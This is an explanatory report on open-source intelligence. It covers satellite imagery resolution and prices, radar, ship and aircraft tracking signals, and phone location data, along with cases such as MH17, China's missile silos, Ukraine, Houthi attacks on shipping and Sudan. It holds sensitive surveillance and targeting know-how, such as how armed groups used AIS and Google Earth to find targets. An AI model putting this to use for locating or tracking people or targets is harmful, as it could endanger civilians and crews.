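# AI and open-source intelligence: how surveillance and targeting capability spreads

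## What open-source intelligence is and why its data became cheap

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence that analysts make from data anyone can obtain or buy, such as news reports, company filings, satellite imagery, social media and the position signals of ships and aircraft. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, defines it in *IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026* (2024) as "intelligence derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that addresses a specific priority, requirement or gap. Under this definition, satellite images are only data until someone uses them to answer a question.

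Overhead photography was once limited to a few states. According to *Responding to OSINT*, from the think tank CSIS, the United States launched 145 reconnaissance missions under its CORONA programme between 1959 and 1972 to photograph the Soviet Union and other closed territory, and no smaller state could match it. Today non-state actors, such as newsrooms, companies, armed groups and individuals, can buy sharper pictures than CORONA took.

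### One case, step by step

Photonics Focus' *Satellite warriors* describes how Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control analyst at the Middlebury Institute in California, and his colleagues studied Russian camps near Ukraine in February 2022. They collected radar pictures from Capella Space, a US satellite company. They located armoured vehicles near the Russian city of Belgorod and saw that the vehicles had left their parking rows and lined up on a road. A colleague then found a TikTok video of the same vehicles. The satellite pictures were easy to date because they carry their capture time, whereas a video's upload time gives only the latest it could have been filmed.

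The group then checked an unrelated source, Google Maps, which colours roads by how slowly phones move along them. At about 3:30 in the morning, Russian time, it showed a traffic jam exactly where the column stood. Lewis remarked that a random traffic jam in Russia means nothing unless one already knows about the armour. Roadblocks had caused the jam, which crept towards the border for an hour. The group posted its conclusion on Twitter, and by 5:00 President Putin had announced the attack.

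Lewis had earlier told reporters to expect an invasion within 24 to 48 hours, so the group predicted it correctly but got the timing somewhat wrong. The reporters thought the radar picture looked blurry and did not use it. The account of this success also comes from the analyst himself, and nobody keeps a list of suspicious traffic jams that turned out to be insignificant.

Locating can be much harder than it was at Belgorod. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, found a previously unknown missile training area of 1,000 square kilometres by matching a short clip from Chinese state television to satellite pictures. Inflatable domes covered the silos there. Within a month, other researchers, including Korda, had searched for the same kind of dome elsewhere and found three fields with room for 320 new silos.

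### Optical pictures

Most satellite pictures are optical, meaning that a telescope records reflected sunlight, so they require daylight and a clear sky. Resolution is the ground size of one pixel. An analyst needs more than one pixel to make anything out, so specialists also use "ground resolved distance", the size of the smallest detail they can separate. IEEE's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* (2022) gives this distance for each grade on a scale from 0 to 9. BlackSky's *Gen-3* rates the US company's 35 cm pictures at grade 5 or better. Grade 5 corresponds to 0.75 to 1.2 m, or roughly two to three and a half pixels in these pictures.

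Applying that ratio to the common products gives a rough guide:

- At 10 m, details under some 20 to 35 m vanish. Large buildings and harbours show; a truck is a fraction of one pixel. At the scale's lowest usable grade, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide*, an analyst can recognise a port by its piers and warehouses but cannot tell a road from a railway.
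- At 3 m, an analyst can notice a large bomber or transport plane, and can see earthworks spread from week to week, without being able to say much about the machines doing the digging.
- At 50 cm, vehicles become countable, and trucks stand apart from cars.
- At 30 cm, vehicle types become recognisable.

Korda writes that people are visible in satellite images at 25 cm resolution, though only as specks. *What is NIIRS*, by Albedo, a company that designs very high-resolution imaging satellites, places recognition of a face at 12.2, well above the top of the NIIRS image-quality scale.

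Revisit rate and delivery time matter as much as sharpness. Revisit rate is how often a fleet can photograph the same place, and delivery time is how long the customer waits for the file after the exposure. One fleet rarely leads on all three, partly because a telescope that resolves finer detail usually covers a narrower strip of ground. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which have 10 m resolution, cover a strip 290 km wide, according to ESA's *Sentinel-2 Mission Guide*. Ikonos, the 1 m satellite that opened the commercial high-resolution market in 1999, covered 11 km, according to *IKONOS*, a US government guide to its products. A narrow-strip satellite has to point at one site and skip the neighbours, so frequent sharp pictures take many satellites.

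BlackSky comes closest to offering everything, with 35 cm pixels, hourly revisits and delivery from 60 minutes after collection, though the delivery figure assumes 16 satellites in orbit. The company gives up area to get the rest, and each picture covers only about 25 square kilometres. The table compares some fleets. Its commercial prices, apart from PlanetScope's, come from EOS Data Analytics' *High-Resolution Imagery Price List*, a reseller's undated list that was online in May 2026.

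| Fleet | Pixel | Revisit | New picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (Europe) | 10 m | 5 days at the equator, 2–3 at mid-latitudes | free |
| PlanetScope (US) | 3 m | every few days or weeks | by subscription |
| KOMPSAT-3 (South Korea) | 50 cm | 1.5 days | $16 per km², 100 km² minimum |
| BlackSky Gen-3 (US) | 35 cm | 15 times a day | $1,100–1,800 per scene |
| SuperView NEO-1 (China) | 30 cm | daily | $25 per km², 100 km² minimum |

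Clouds lengthen all of these intervals. LandInfo (2026), a US reseller, counts an image with up to 15% cloud cover as an acceptable delivery and charges $20 more per square kilometre to guarantee no more than 5%.

### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud because the satellite sends its own microwave pulses to the ground and records the strength and delay of the echoes. Sharp images are hard to get because a radar beam spreads by an angle of about λ/D, the wavelength divided by the antenna's length. NASA's *Get to Know SAR* gives the example of a 10 cm wavelength and a 10 m antenna, which at a distance of 1,000 km illuminate a patch 10 km wide, far too coarse to pick out a building.

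The solution is to use the satellite's motion. The beam covers each point on the ground for 10 km of the flight path, and engineers can calculate exactly how the distance to that point changes along the way. A computer corrects each echo for this change and adds the echoes together, as if one antenna 10 km long had received them. The signal's round trip halves the angle again, so an antenna of length L resolves λR/2L at distance R. Since L here equals λR/D, the resolution is D/2, or 5 m, whatever the distance. Satellites that keep the beam on one spot gather echoes for longer and resolve finer detail. ICEYE (2026), a Finnish company, offers detail as fine as 16 cm.

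Radar pictures take training to read. Calm water looks black, buildings look very bright, and mountaintops seem to lean towards the satellite. Radar is especially useful for comparison over time, because when a satellite repeats the same path, software can subtract one pass from another and reveal very small changes. In one example from Korda, an optical picture of a site shows only that a road leads in, while the radar comparison shows that something disturbed the roads between the two dates, possibly construction work or heavy vehicles.

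### Ship and aircraft signals

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio signal in which a ship broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed. International rules require it on ships of 300 gross tonnage and up on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 and up on other voyages, and all passenger ships. Crews must normally keep it on. Regulators designed it to prevent collisions, and anyone with a receiver can pick it up. In December 2004 the safety committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, condemned the publication of AIS data on the web as a danger to ships, according to IMO's *AIS transponders*. Several companies nonetheless now sell the data worldwide.

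The weakness of AIS is that each ship reports on itself. The 2026 Iran war, which began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February, exposed this weakness. On 21 April the tracking firm Windward counted 296 vessels off the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, of which 74 were transmitting, according to Fortune's *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem* (2026). Ships that do transmit may broadcast false positions, because fake satellite-navigation signals sent from shore can mislead the GPS receiver that feeds the AIS. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* describes supertankers that appeared to circle over dry land. *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), from the shipowners' association BIMCO, warns that attackers have also placed fake AIS echoes near a ship's course to make it turn or slow down. Radar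 satellites can help detect ships that aren't transmitting, since a steel hull returns an echo whether or not its transmitter is on.

ADS-B does for aircraft what AIS does for ships. The aircraft works out its position by satellite navigation and broadcasts it along with its speed, heading and altitude. According to Flightradar24's *How We Track Flights with ADS-B*, one ground receiver covers 250 to 450 km, which leaves gaps over oceans and thinly populated land. ADS-B is also vulnerable to GPS interference, but the resulting errors are useful. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) describes a way to detect interference from abrupt jumps in the positions that aircraft report. A US rule lets government aircraft on sensitive operations switch the signal off, according to Defense Daily's *FAA Allows Military Aircraft to Turn Off ADS-B Transmissions*.

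### Posts and phone records

Social media provide details that satellites can't, such as faces, unit badges, voices and the inside of a damaged building. Molfar, a Ukrainian company, searches Russian soldiers' posts for clues to where their units are, according to CSIS. But people repost old footage as new, platforms usually remove the technical data that cameras store with pictures, and coverage depends on who has a phone and dares to post.

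Commercial phone-location records come from ordinary apps, many of which collect the phone's position and pass it, with an advertising identifier, to advertisers and data brokers, who sell it on. A typical row contains the identifier, coordinates and a time, but no name. Still, very few people could own a phone that is at one address at night and another during the working day. The records miss every phone without such an app, and their accuracy varies from metres to whole districts. They also track the phone rather than its owner, who may have lent it or left it at home.

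### Why the data became cheap

Satellites have become smaller. Ikonos weighed about 730 kg (1,600 pounds), according to the Federation of American Scientists. ICEYE's current radar satellites weigh under 100 kg, while older radar satellites weighed several tonnes and cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, according to the trade site New Space Economy. ICEYE said in July 2026 that it had launched 76 satellites, was building 50 a year and aimed to build 100 a year by 2027.

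Governments also gave data away. The first Sentinel-2 satellite was launched in June 2015, and the European Space Agency provides the images free to everyone, according to its *Sentinel-2 Data Products and Access*. The distributor Sentinel Hub estimates that they usually go online 6 to 12 hours after capture. Governments also pay for much of the commercial satellite imagery industry. The US spy-satellite agency awarded Maxar (now Vantor) a ten-year contract worth $3.2 billion, which Geoawesome's *Demystifying satellite data pricing* calls the largest in the industry's history. Such contracts probably cover much of a company's fixed costs, so it can sell single images cheaply to small customers.

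Hobbyists built most of the receiver network that tracks aircraft. Flightradar24 counts over 50,000 connected ground stations, and supplied only about 7,000 of them itself. ADS-B Exchange has over 25,000 receivers and displays every aircraft broadcast as received. But receivers are concentrated where volunteers live. *OpenSky Report 2025*, a study of another volunteer network, found that most sensors that joined between 2018 and 2025 improved reception only at low altitude in regions that already had coverage, such as Europe and the United States.

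Resellers removed the paperwork from buying satellite pictures. In May 2026, SkyFi's *Buy Satellite & Geospatial Data* listed existing optical pictures from $15, new ones from $200 and radar pictures from $450, with no contract. LandInfo's January 2026 price list is more typical of the trade. Its prices per square kilometre for Vantor's colour pictures are $25.50 from the archive and $32.50 new at 30 cm resolution, and $15 and $25 at 50 cm. The minimum order is 25 square kilometres, so a new 30 cm picture costs at least $812.50, and an 80% surcharge applies in high-demand areas.

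The price of the sharpest satellite pictures has hardly changed. Geoawesome, in about 2023, put 100 square kilometres of new 30 cm imagery at $2,900, a little under LandInfo's rate today. But the price of any given level of detail has fallen, and so has the size of the smallest purchase. In April 2001 the reseller GEMI sold 1 m pictures from $18 per square kilometre with a 100 square kilometre minimum (*Carterra Satellite Imagery*, 2001), so the cheapest order cost $1,800. LandInfo now sells 1 m archive pictures for $4 per square kilometre, and its cheapest order costs $100. Waiting times have fallen even further. The US government's Ikonos guide gave expected delivery times of 10 to 14 days for an archive picture and 60 days for a new one, on CD-ROM.

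Frequent, detailed satellite imagery is still expensive. A daily 30 cm picture of one 25 square kilometre site would cost over $24,000 a month at LandInfo's standard rate, and Korda calls the necessary imagery prohibitively expensive for many individual researchers. Fast delivery costs extra, and an emergency order for a BlackSky scene is $3,500 on the EOS price list. Companies can also restrict who buys their imagery. During the Iran war, the US company Planet Labs moved to managed access for the region, releasing pictures case by case to approved users.

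### From pictures to labels and text

Cheap data piles up faster than people can look at it, so software examines much of it. An object detector is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn labelled boxes around aircraft, ships or trucks. The program predicts boxes and labels, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. Given a new picture, the trained detector returns boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. Satellite pictures suit object detection well because most satellites pass over a place at the same time of day and from the same angle, as the geographer Ollie Ballinger told Photonics Focus. BlackSky's software labels over 35 types of object.

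The user chooses the score above which a box counts as a detection. Lowering this threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how rare the object is. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the objects it should and wrongly flags 1% of empty image tiles. Over a busy airfield where half of 1,000 tiles contain an aircraft, it raises 450 correct alarms and 5 false ones. In a search of a million tiles of countryside with 100 launchers among them, it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. The detector is therefore excellent for watching a known site but nearly useless on its own for finding an unknown one.

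A multimodal model takes in images as well as text. It cuts the picture into small squares, turns each into a list of numbers and feeds these, with the user's question, to a language model, which writes an answer piece by piece. Nobody has to label the object in advance, so a user can ask what language a shop sign is in, or whether a bridge looks passable. But the model doesn't give a score as a detector does, and it can fluently describe things that are not in the picture.

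Companies link such tools in a process they call tipping and cueing, in which one sensor's finding directs another sensor. BlackSky takes heat signatures from US government weather satellites and automatically points its own satellites at the hot spots. Scott Herman of Maxar told Photonics Focus that the process sometimes runs without human intervention.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces break a strike into steps: find the target, identify it, track it, decide, attack, and assess the damage. US doctrine uses a close variant, "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". Open data helps with some of these steps more than others. Low-resolution imagery of wide areas and AIS help find targets, and 30 cm imagery helps identify them.

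Satellite imagery is poorly suited to tracking moving targets. When satellites photograph a site every hour and delivery takes another hour, a customer's newest image can be two hours old. A truck travelling at 50 km/h can cover 100 km in that time. The delay matters less for bunkers and fuel depots because they stay in place. Ships and aircraft are easier to track than other moving targets because they broadcast their positions, unless the crew turns off the transmitter.

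Deciding to attack requires a judgement about whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable, and attacking requires a weapon that can reach the target. Imagery companies sell neither the judgement nor the weapon. But assessing the damage afterward has become cheap. Ballinger maps destroyed buildings in Ukraine and Gaza using free European radar data. Rubble scatters a radar pulse differently from a standing wall, so Ballinger compares wartime echoes with a year of echoes from before the war.

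## How investigators, companies and armed groups came to use it

### One-metre pictures for sale

A 1992 US law let private firms apply for licences to run imaging satellites, and a presidential directive of March 1994 let them sell detailed pictures abroad. No company had such pictures to sell yet. Space Imaging, a Colorado company, launched its Ikonos imaging satellite in September 1999.

From then on a private group could pick a site inside a closed country and order a picture of it. Within months the Federation of American Scientists had done so. In January 2000 it published Ikonos pictures of the North Korean site that had launched a rocket over Japan in August 1998, and concluded that the site could not support an extensive test programme because it had no paved roads or propellant storage. The pictures didn't settle how dangerous the missile was, since North Korea had evidently managed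 the 1998 launch without either. New Ikonos pictures also took a long time to arrive, so the method suited only places that change slowly.

### Google Earth and its first armed users

Google released Google Earth, a free program that shows satellite and aerial pictures on a globe, in June 2005. Users no longer had to pay or place a minimum order, but they could not choose the date, and many pictures were months or years old. These limits hardly matter for studying a factory or a launch pad. Arms Control Wonk's *Open-source intelligence*, a collection of posts from the blog where Jeffrey Lewis writes, shows outside analysts measuring such sites from 2008 on. In the earliest post, Geoff Forden explains how to work out heights from shadows. A picture taken from above shows a tower's width but not its height, which is the shadow's length multiplied by the tangent of the sun's angle above the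 horizon. Anyone can calculate that angle from the place, date and time. The collection also includes a 2015 podcast episode about two then-recent cases in which open-source analysis went badly wrong.

Insurgents in Iraq also used Google Earth. Thomas Harding reported in the Daily Telegraph in January 2007 that British troops had raided houses in Basra and found Google Earth printouts of their own bases. The pictures showed tents, lavatory blocks and where lightly armoured Land Rovers were parked, and someone had written one camp's coordinates on the back. The account came from army sources, and I know of no court or UN body that tested it. The insurgents already knew where the bases were, but the printouts could show them which part of a base held sleeping soldiers.

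Armed groups also used informants. *Information Recon*, an article by a US Marine officer named Gage, describes Iraqi and Taliban networks of informants who warned of coalition movements by mobile phone. Gage puts their number in the hundreds of thousands but doesn't show how anyone counted them. An informant could also report whether the tents in an old picture were still there.

In November 2008 ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based group, killed 166 people in Mumbai. James Glanz, Sebastian Rotella and David Sanger reported in the New York Times in 2014 that the group's technology chief and other plotters had used Google Earth to show the gunmen routes to their targets. The court record puts more emphasis on scouting in person. David Headley, an American who scouted for the group, admitted in a March 2010 US plea agreement that he had made five long trips to Mumbai, filmed the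 targets and recorded possible landing places with a GPS device. Unlike satellite pictures, his videos could show entrances and interiors.

Open information probably mattered more once the attack had begun. Handlers in Pakistan watched live Indian television coverage and phoned the gunmen to report what they saw of the security forces. When the Supreme Court of India upheld the surviving gunman's death sentence in August 2012, it criticised the broadcasters for this coverage.

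### Phones and social media: flight MH17

By 2014 many people carried phones that could take pictures and post them to social media, so investigators could look for pictures that residents had already taken. On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over a part of eastern Ukraine held by pro-Russian separatists, killing all 298 people on board. Bellingcat, an investigative group that the British blogger Eliot Higgins had founded that month, set out to trace a Buk, a Soviet-designed tracked anti-aircraft missile launcher, which people had photographed in the area. It published its main findings in November as *Origin of the Separatists’ Buk* (2014).

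The investigators began with the route. They matched buildings and roads to find where each picture was taken, then used shadows to estimate the time. At a known place and date, a shadow's direction shows where the sun was, and therefore the time of day.

| Place | Picture | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Donetsk | Photograph in Paris Match; launcher on a low-loader truck | About 11:00, according to the magazine; shadows agree |
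| Zuhres, 36 km further east | Video | 11:40, according to a deleted tweet; unconfirmed |
| Torez | Photograph | About 12:30 from shadows; residents tweeted at 12:07, 12:15 and 12:26 |
| Snizhne | Photograph and video; launcher driving itself | About 13:30 from shadows; Associated Press reporters saw it at about 13:20 |
| Luhansk | Video; at least one missile missing | Probably early on 18 July |

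Some posts appeared before the aircraft fell, when nobody had a reason to invent them. The Luhansk video, which Ukraine's interior ministry released, was the most contested. Russia's defence ministry said on 21 July that a billboard in the video proved it was filmed in Krasnoarmeysk, a town under Ukrainian control. A Luhansk resident photographed the same billboard, and Bellingcat located the scene in separatist-held Luhansk.

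The investigators then asked where the launcher had come from. They collected 16 videos of a military convoy that drove from Kursk, in Russia, to Millerovo, near the Ukrainian border, between 23 and 25 June. Soldiers of the Russian army's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade had posted photographs of vehicles with the same number plates, which tied the convoy to their unit. Eight of the videos showed a launcher that Bellingcat called 3x2 because its three-digit number had lost the middle digit.

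The launcher's markings matched those in the Paris Match photograph from Donetsk. Crews do not paint markings in the same place on every vehicle, so the spacing between the number, a transport symbol and a stray white splash differs from one launcher to the next. The investigators used software to flatten the photograph and laid it over a frame from the convoy, and the marks lined up. They also compared damage to the skirt, the strip above the tracks, by tracing its edge in pictures of five numbered launchers. 3x2 fitted best, except in one stretch. They reasoned that a dent sticking outwards would distort a flattened photograph at that point, and found one there in two convoy videos shot from other angles. This is the most convincing step in the report, because the videos could have shown an undamaged skirt.

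The comparison was small, however, and Bellingcat gave no error rate. It also included a 2010 photograph of a launcher numbered 332, which was not the best match. Bellingcat's *The lost digit* (2016) returned to the question of the missing digit. When official investigators released another photograph of the launcher the next year, Bellingcat's *JIT Publishes New Photograph of Buk 332 from Day of MH17 Downing* (2017) identified it as 332. If the 2010 photograph shows the same vehicle, its skirt had changed in four years. This kind of match is therefore good evidence over a few weeks but much weaker over several years.

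A joint team from Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine ran the official inquiry. It reached the same conclusion about the brigade in May 2018, three and a half years after Bellingcat, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Update investigation JIT MH17* (2018). Its investigators made their own "fingerprint" of the launcher and compared it with many others. They acknowledged that Bellingcat had reached the conclusion earlier, and explained that their own evidence had to stand up in court and took time to validate.

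In November 2022 a Dutch court sentenced three men to life imprisonment for the downing of flight MH17 and acquitted a fourth, according to the District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day in court* (2022). Online pictures were part of the evidence. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) describes the judges' use of photographs of the missile's smoke trail taken from two towns, Torez and Snizhne. The photographs gave only a direction from each town, and the two directions crossed just west of the village of Pervomaiskyi. The photographer in Torez testified, and forensic experts examined the camera and memory card. Two photographs from Snizhne came from the internet, and nobody identified the person who took them.

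The judges combined these with satellite pictures of the field, an eyewitness from the separatist side, Buk fragments from the wreckage and from a crew member's body, intercepted phone calls, and records of which phone masts the escorts' phones had used. They found it inconceivable that anyone could have forged so much varied evidence so quickly. The calls, which volunteers could not have collected, were the main evidence of who had ordered and escorted the launcher.

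Neither kind of evidence identified the crew. Bellingcat's *MH17* (2016) described 14 officers of the brigade's second battalion, partly concealing their identities, but the court could not establish who gave the order to fire, or why. Russia still rejects the findings. Its foreign ministry hopes to use a case at the International Court of Justice to show that the investigators and courts were biased, according to *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) from the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ. In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing.

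### Daily pictures: China's missile silos

Tracing the Buk depended on witnesses with phones, who are scarce in the Chinese desert. Planet Labs' fleet of small satellites made a search there possible by photographing nearly all the world's land every day at a resolution of about 3 m.

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the Middlebury Institute, found 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in Gansu province. Eveleth spent weeks examining commercial satellite images, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021). Eveleth knew what to look for because Hans Kristensen had already located a training area with the same inflatable domes, where parts of a silo lay in the open beside them.

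Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, explain why sharper pictures alone would have failed. The site covers some 700 square miles and a typical high-resolution picture covers 30, so an analyst would have needed at least 23 pictures to see the whole site once, and would first have had to know where to point the satellite. The domes, however, are big enough to see in coarser pictures. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* puts each at about 4,125 square metres. A square of that area is 64 m wide, or about 21 pixels in a picture with 3 m pixels.

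Matt Korda found a second silo field near Hami the next month, 380 km to the north-west. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reports only 14 domes standing there and ground cleared for another 19. The estimate of 110 silos came from extending the regular grid, in which silos are about 3 km apart. In August a research unit at the US Air Force's Air University disclosed a third field near Ordos, according to Kristensen and Korda (2021).

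The trenches linking groups of ten sites to what looked like control centres, the visible excavations for silos, and the apparent confirmation from US officials are evidence against some commentators' suggestion that the structures were wind turbines. Lewis and Eveleth first said that work at Yumen began after February 2021, but publicly corrected this because older pictures showed that it had begun in March 2020.

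None of the pictures could show how many silos would hold missiles. China built decoy silos in the 1980s, and Lewis leaned strongly towards the view that it would move a few missiles among many silos, while Eveleth was neutral. If China instead filled every silo in the Yumen and Hami fields, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the number of warheads on its long-range land-based missiles could rise from about 185 to 415 with one warhead per missile, or to more than 875 with three. The Pentagon, which has secret sources, judged in its December 2025 report on China's forces that China had probably loaded more than 100 silos across the three fields, about a third of the total.

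### Ukraine: companies that sell analysis, and civilians who report

Companies began to sell interpretation of satellite pictures to customers who could not read them themselves. *The Glass Battlefield*, from the Middle East Forum, a US policy think tank, compares what different publishers produced from satellite pictures of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. News agencies printed before-and-after pairs, often with no scale or coordinates. The Institute for the Study of War, another think tank, added maps, dates and a first assessment of the damage. An analytical firm called Contested Ground issued numbered reports with enlarged views of radars and missile launchers. Each of these products took more skilled labour than the one before.

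The business is attractive because a company can sell the same ship count or damage assessment to many subscribers at almost no extra cost. Buyers include banks, farm businesses, news outlets and charities, but governments are the largest. Governments also want tools that narrow a search. For example, the US Army's 25th Infantry Division has experimented with using cheap commercial images to decide where to point scarcer sensors.

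Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 drew these companies into the war. According to CSIS, BlackSky altered the planned orbits of two satellites to give Ukraine more pictures. Ukraine also used data from the US company HawkEye 360, which locates radio transmitters from space, to find Russian units by the signals from their GPS jammers. CSIS credits ICEYE's radar pictures with helping Ukraine to locate over 7,000 Russian sites and positions within months and to destroy hundreds of Russian assets. A private charity, the Serhiy Prytula Charity Foundation, signed the ICEYE deal for the army in August 2022 and paid with donations from the public, although CSIS describes it as a state purchase. Companies including the Chinese firm MizarVision have since published detailed pictures of US forces.

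Civilians inside Ukraine supplied what satellites missed. Strictly speaking their reports are not OSINT, because they go privately to the government, but they rely on the same phones that made MH17 traceable. Gage describes two tools:

- eVorog ("e-Enemy") is a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram. It asks the user short questions about what they have seen and adds the phone's location. Reports can reach the system within seconds, and users add detail as they answer further questions. Software that processes text then does much of the sorting for the Ukrainian military.
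- ePPO is an air-defence app. Someone who sees or hears a drone or cruise missile presses one button, and the report supplements radar, which has trouble with low-flying targets. It has hundreds of thousands of users. A comparable US military reporting tool, EagleEyes, takes at least 17 clicks.

Both tools check the user's identity through Diia, Ukraine's government app, which makes it harder for Russian agents to flood them with false reports. An honest report can still be wrong or out of date. Ukraine's security service said in March 2022 that chatbot messages had helped it strike Russian vehicles near Kyiv, and officials credited ePPO with helping shoot down a cruise missile that October. These claims come from one side in a war and do not include how many reports led to nothing.

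Civilians who report enemy positions can also lose their legal protection. Under the law of war, civilians may be attacked while they take a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about whether sending a position by phone counts. According to Gage, the US government would probably say that it usually does not, while allies who follow the guidance of the International Committee of the Red Cross may disagree. An app that warns other civilians is safer for its users than one that helps to destroy the enemy, and Ukraine's tools do both. Gage treats this as a risk for commanders to weigh and argues that Russia attacks civilians anyway. But the civilians who send the reports bear most of the risk, and they may not know about it.

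### Ship tracking in the Red Sea

The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, attacked about 50 commercial vessels between November 2023 and June 2024. According to CSIS, they used AIS data to follow ships. Turning off a ship's AIS transmitter gives only limited protection, because merchant ships keep to efficient and therefore predictable routes, so an attacker can project a ship's position from its last known course and speed.

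In the first big attack, on 19 November 2023, the Houthis landed a helicopter on the car carrier Galaxy Leader. The Associated Press checked tracking data and reported that the ship's AIS tracking signal had been switched off. The hijackers may have worked from its earlier track or had another source. The White House said in December 2023 that tactical intelligence from Iran had been critical to the Houthis' targeting. That claim comes from a party to the conflict, while the evidence that the Houthis used AIS comes largely from press and think-tank accounts. They could have used both, so it is hard to say how many of the attacks would have failed without the public data.

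The Houthis could know a ship's position without knowing whether they wanted to hit it. In February 2024, according to US Central Command, they fired on the Star Iris, a bulk carrier taking corn to Iran, their sponsor.

### Sudan

Researchers have also used commercial satellite images to record atrocities in places that journalists cannot reach. Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been at war since April 2023. The Humanitarian Research Lab at the Yale School of Public Health has monitored the war from the United States, at first with US State Department funding. Its analysts spot burning villages using NASA satellites that detect heat, compare commercial images from before and after, and check their findings against local news and social media.

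In 2025 the lab mapped an earth wall that the RSF was building around El Fasher, the last big city the army held in Darfur. By late August the wall was about 31 km long, and it hampered escape and supply. The RSF captured the army's headquarters there on 26 October. Within days the lab reported new objects 1.3 to 2 m long on the ground beside RSF vehicles, some next to patches of reddish earth, and judged them consistent with human bodies. In December it counted 150 clusters of such objects in and around the city.

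At a resolution of 30 cm, an object of that length is only four to seven pixels long. That is too few for an analyst to recognise a person, so the finding depends on context. The objects were absent from earlier images and lay where survivors and the perpetrators' own videos placed killings. The World Health Organization said on 29 October that it had reports of more than 460 people killed at the city's Saudi Maternity Hospital, which the lab had also examined. Such images are good evidence of when and where killing took place. They cannot be used to count the dead reliably, since bodies overlap, lie indoors or are buried, and they do not identify the killers by name. The prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court said in November 2025 that it was taking steps to preserve evidence from the city.

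The lab had warned for months that a massacre was likely if El Fasher fell.

### What stayed scarce

Skilled analysts remained rare even as pictures became common. Kristensen, who is self-taught, has spent more than 20 years learning to count nuclear weapons. In 2010 he and Robert Norris estimated the US stockpile at 5,100 warheads, just as the government declassified the true figure of 5,113. Korda writes that learning where to look and what to look for can take years, and that few places outside the intelligence agencies teach it. The Federation of American Scientists started a training camp for about two dozen people in 2025, and its second, in June 2026, drew more than 250 applications. Korda worries that untrained enthusiasts with the same tools will spread confident mistakes.

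Time was the other constraint on investigators. Bellingcat needed almost four months to trace a launcher that had crossed eastern Ukraine in a day. The delay didn't matter for assigning blame, but findings that late would have been useless to anyone trying to warn the aircraft or destroy the launcher.

Armed groups also need weapons accurate enough to hit a target once they know its location. A fighter from the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades told the Guardian in October 2007 that the group took details of Israeli targets from Google Earth, but its rockets were unguided and too inaccurate to hit a chosen building. The Houthis had much better weapons, including anti-ship missiles, and their targets broadcast their own positions. They had attacked roughly 50 ships by June 2024 and sunk two.

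## Four views on the spread of this capability

Cheap data helped volunteers trace the missile launcher that shot down flight MH17, and it helped the Houthis follow merchant ships. People who accept both facts disagree about what governments should do. Investigators mostly want the data to stay open. Some members of the US Congress and some military officers want companies to hold it back. Sceptics, several of them current or former US officials, think the press has overstated how much weak actors have gained. Privacy scholars and regulators worry less about armies than about private people. The 2026 Iran war, in which US satellite companies restricted access to their pictures of the region, prompted many of these people to state their positions publicly.

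### Open access lets outsiders check governments

The Economist's *The promise of open-source intelligence* welcomes OSINT as a threat to wrongdoers and to governments with something to hide. It contrasts OSINT's promise with the earlier hope that the internet would spread freedom, which failed because authoritarian states learned to use the internet and bad information often drove out good.

Supporters of open access argue that satellites can photograph war damage even when governments censor other evidence. During the Iran war, Iran's internet blackout limited what civilians could send abroad, according to Michigan Public (2026). Gulf governments detained dozens of people while suppressing images of Iranian drone attacks, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the US journalism magazine CJR.

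Their main example is a strike on a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February, which killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied US involvement. Reporters used satellite pictures to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify it as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, responded to the journalists' findings by saying that open sources were not the place to settle what had happened. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had also found the US responsible.

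Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that timing decides whether such checking works. In the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, people still contest what happened, and without pictures the public has to trust official claims when it should be testing them. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, made the narrower claim to GIJN that a delay mainly makes investigators less certain early on, so they have to qualify their findings until the pictures arrive.

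Emily Tripp directs Airwars, a London group that monitors harm to civilians in war. Airwars used Planet's satellite pictures to document harm from US actions in Yemen and to identify the Israeli military vehicles probably responsible for a 2023 attack on the Lebanese border that killed the Reuters journalist Issam Abdallah. Tripp values the pictures because they can contradict an official account, but worries about depending on them. In Tripp's view, people increasingly need expensive imagery to tell a story of harm and have powerful people believe it. More access would not fully solve this, because witnesses without a satellite picture would still count for less.

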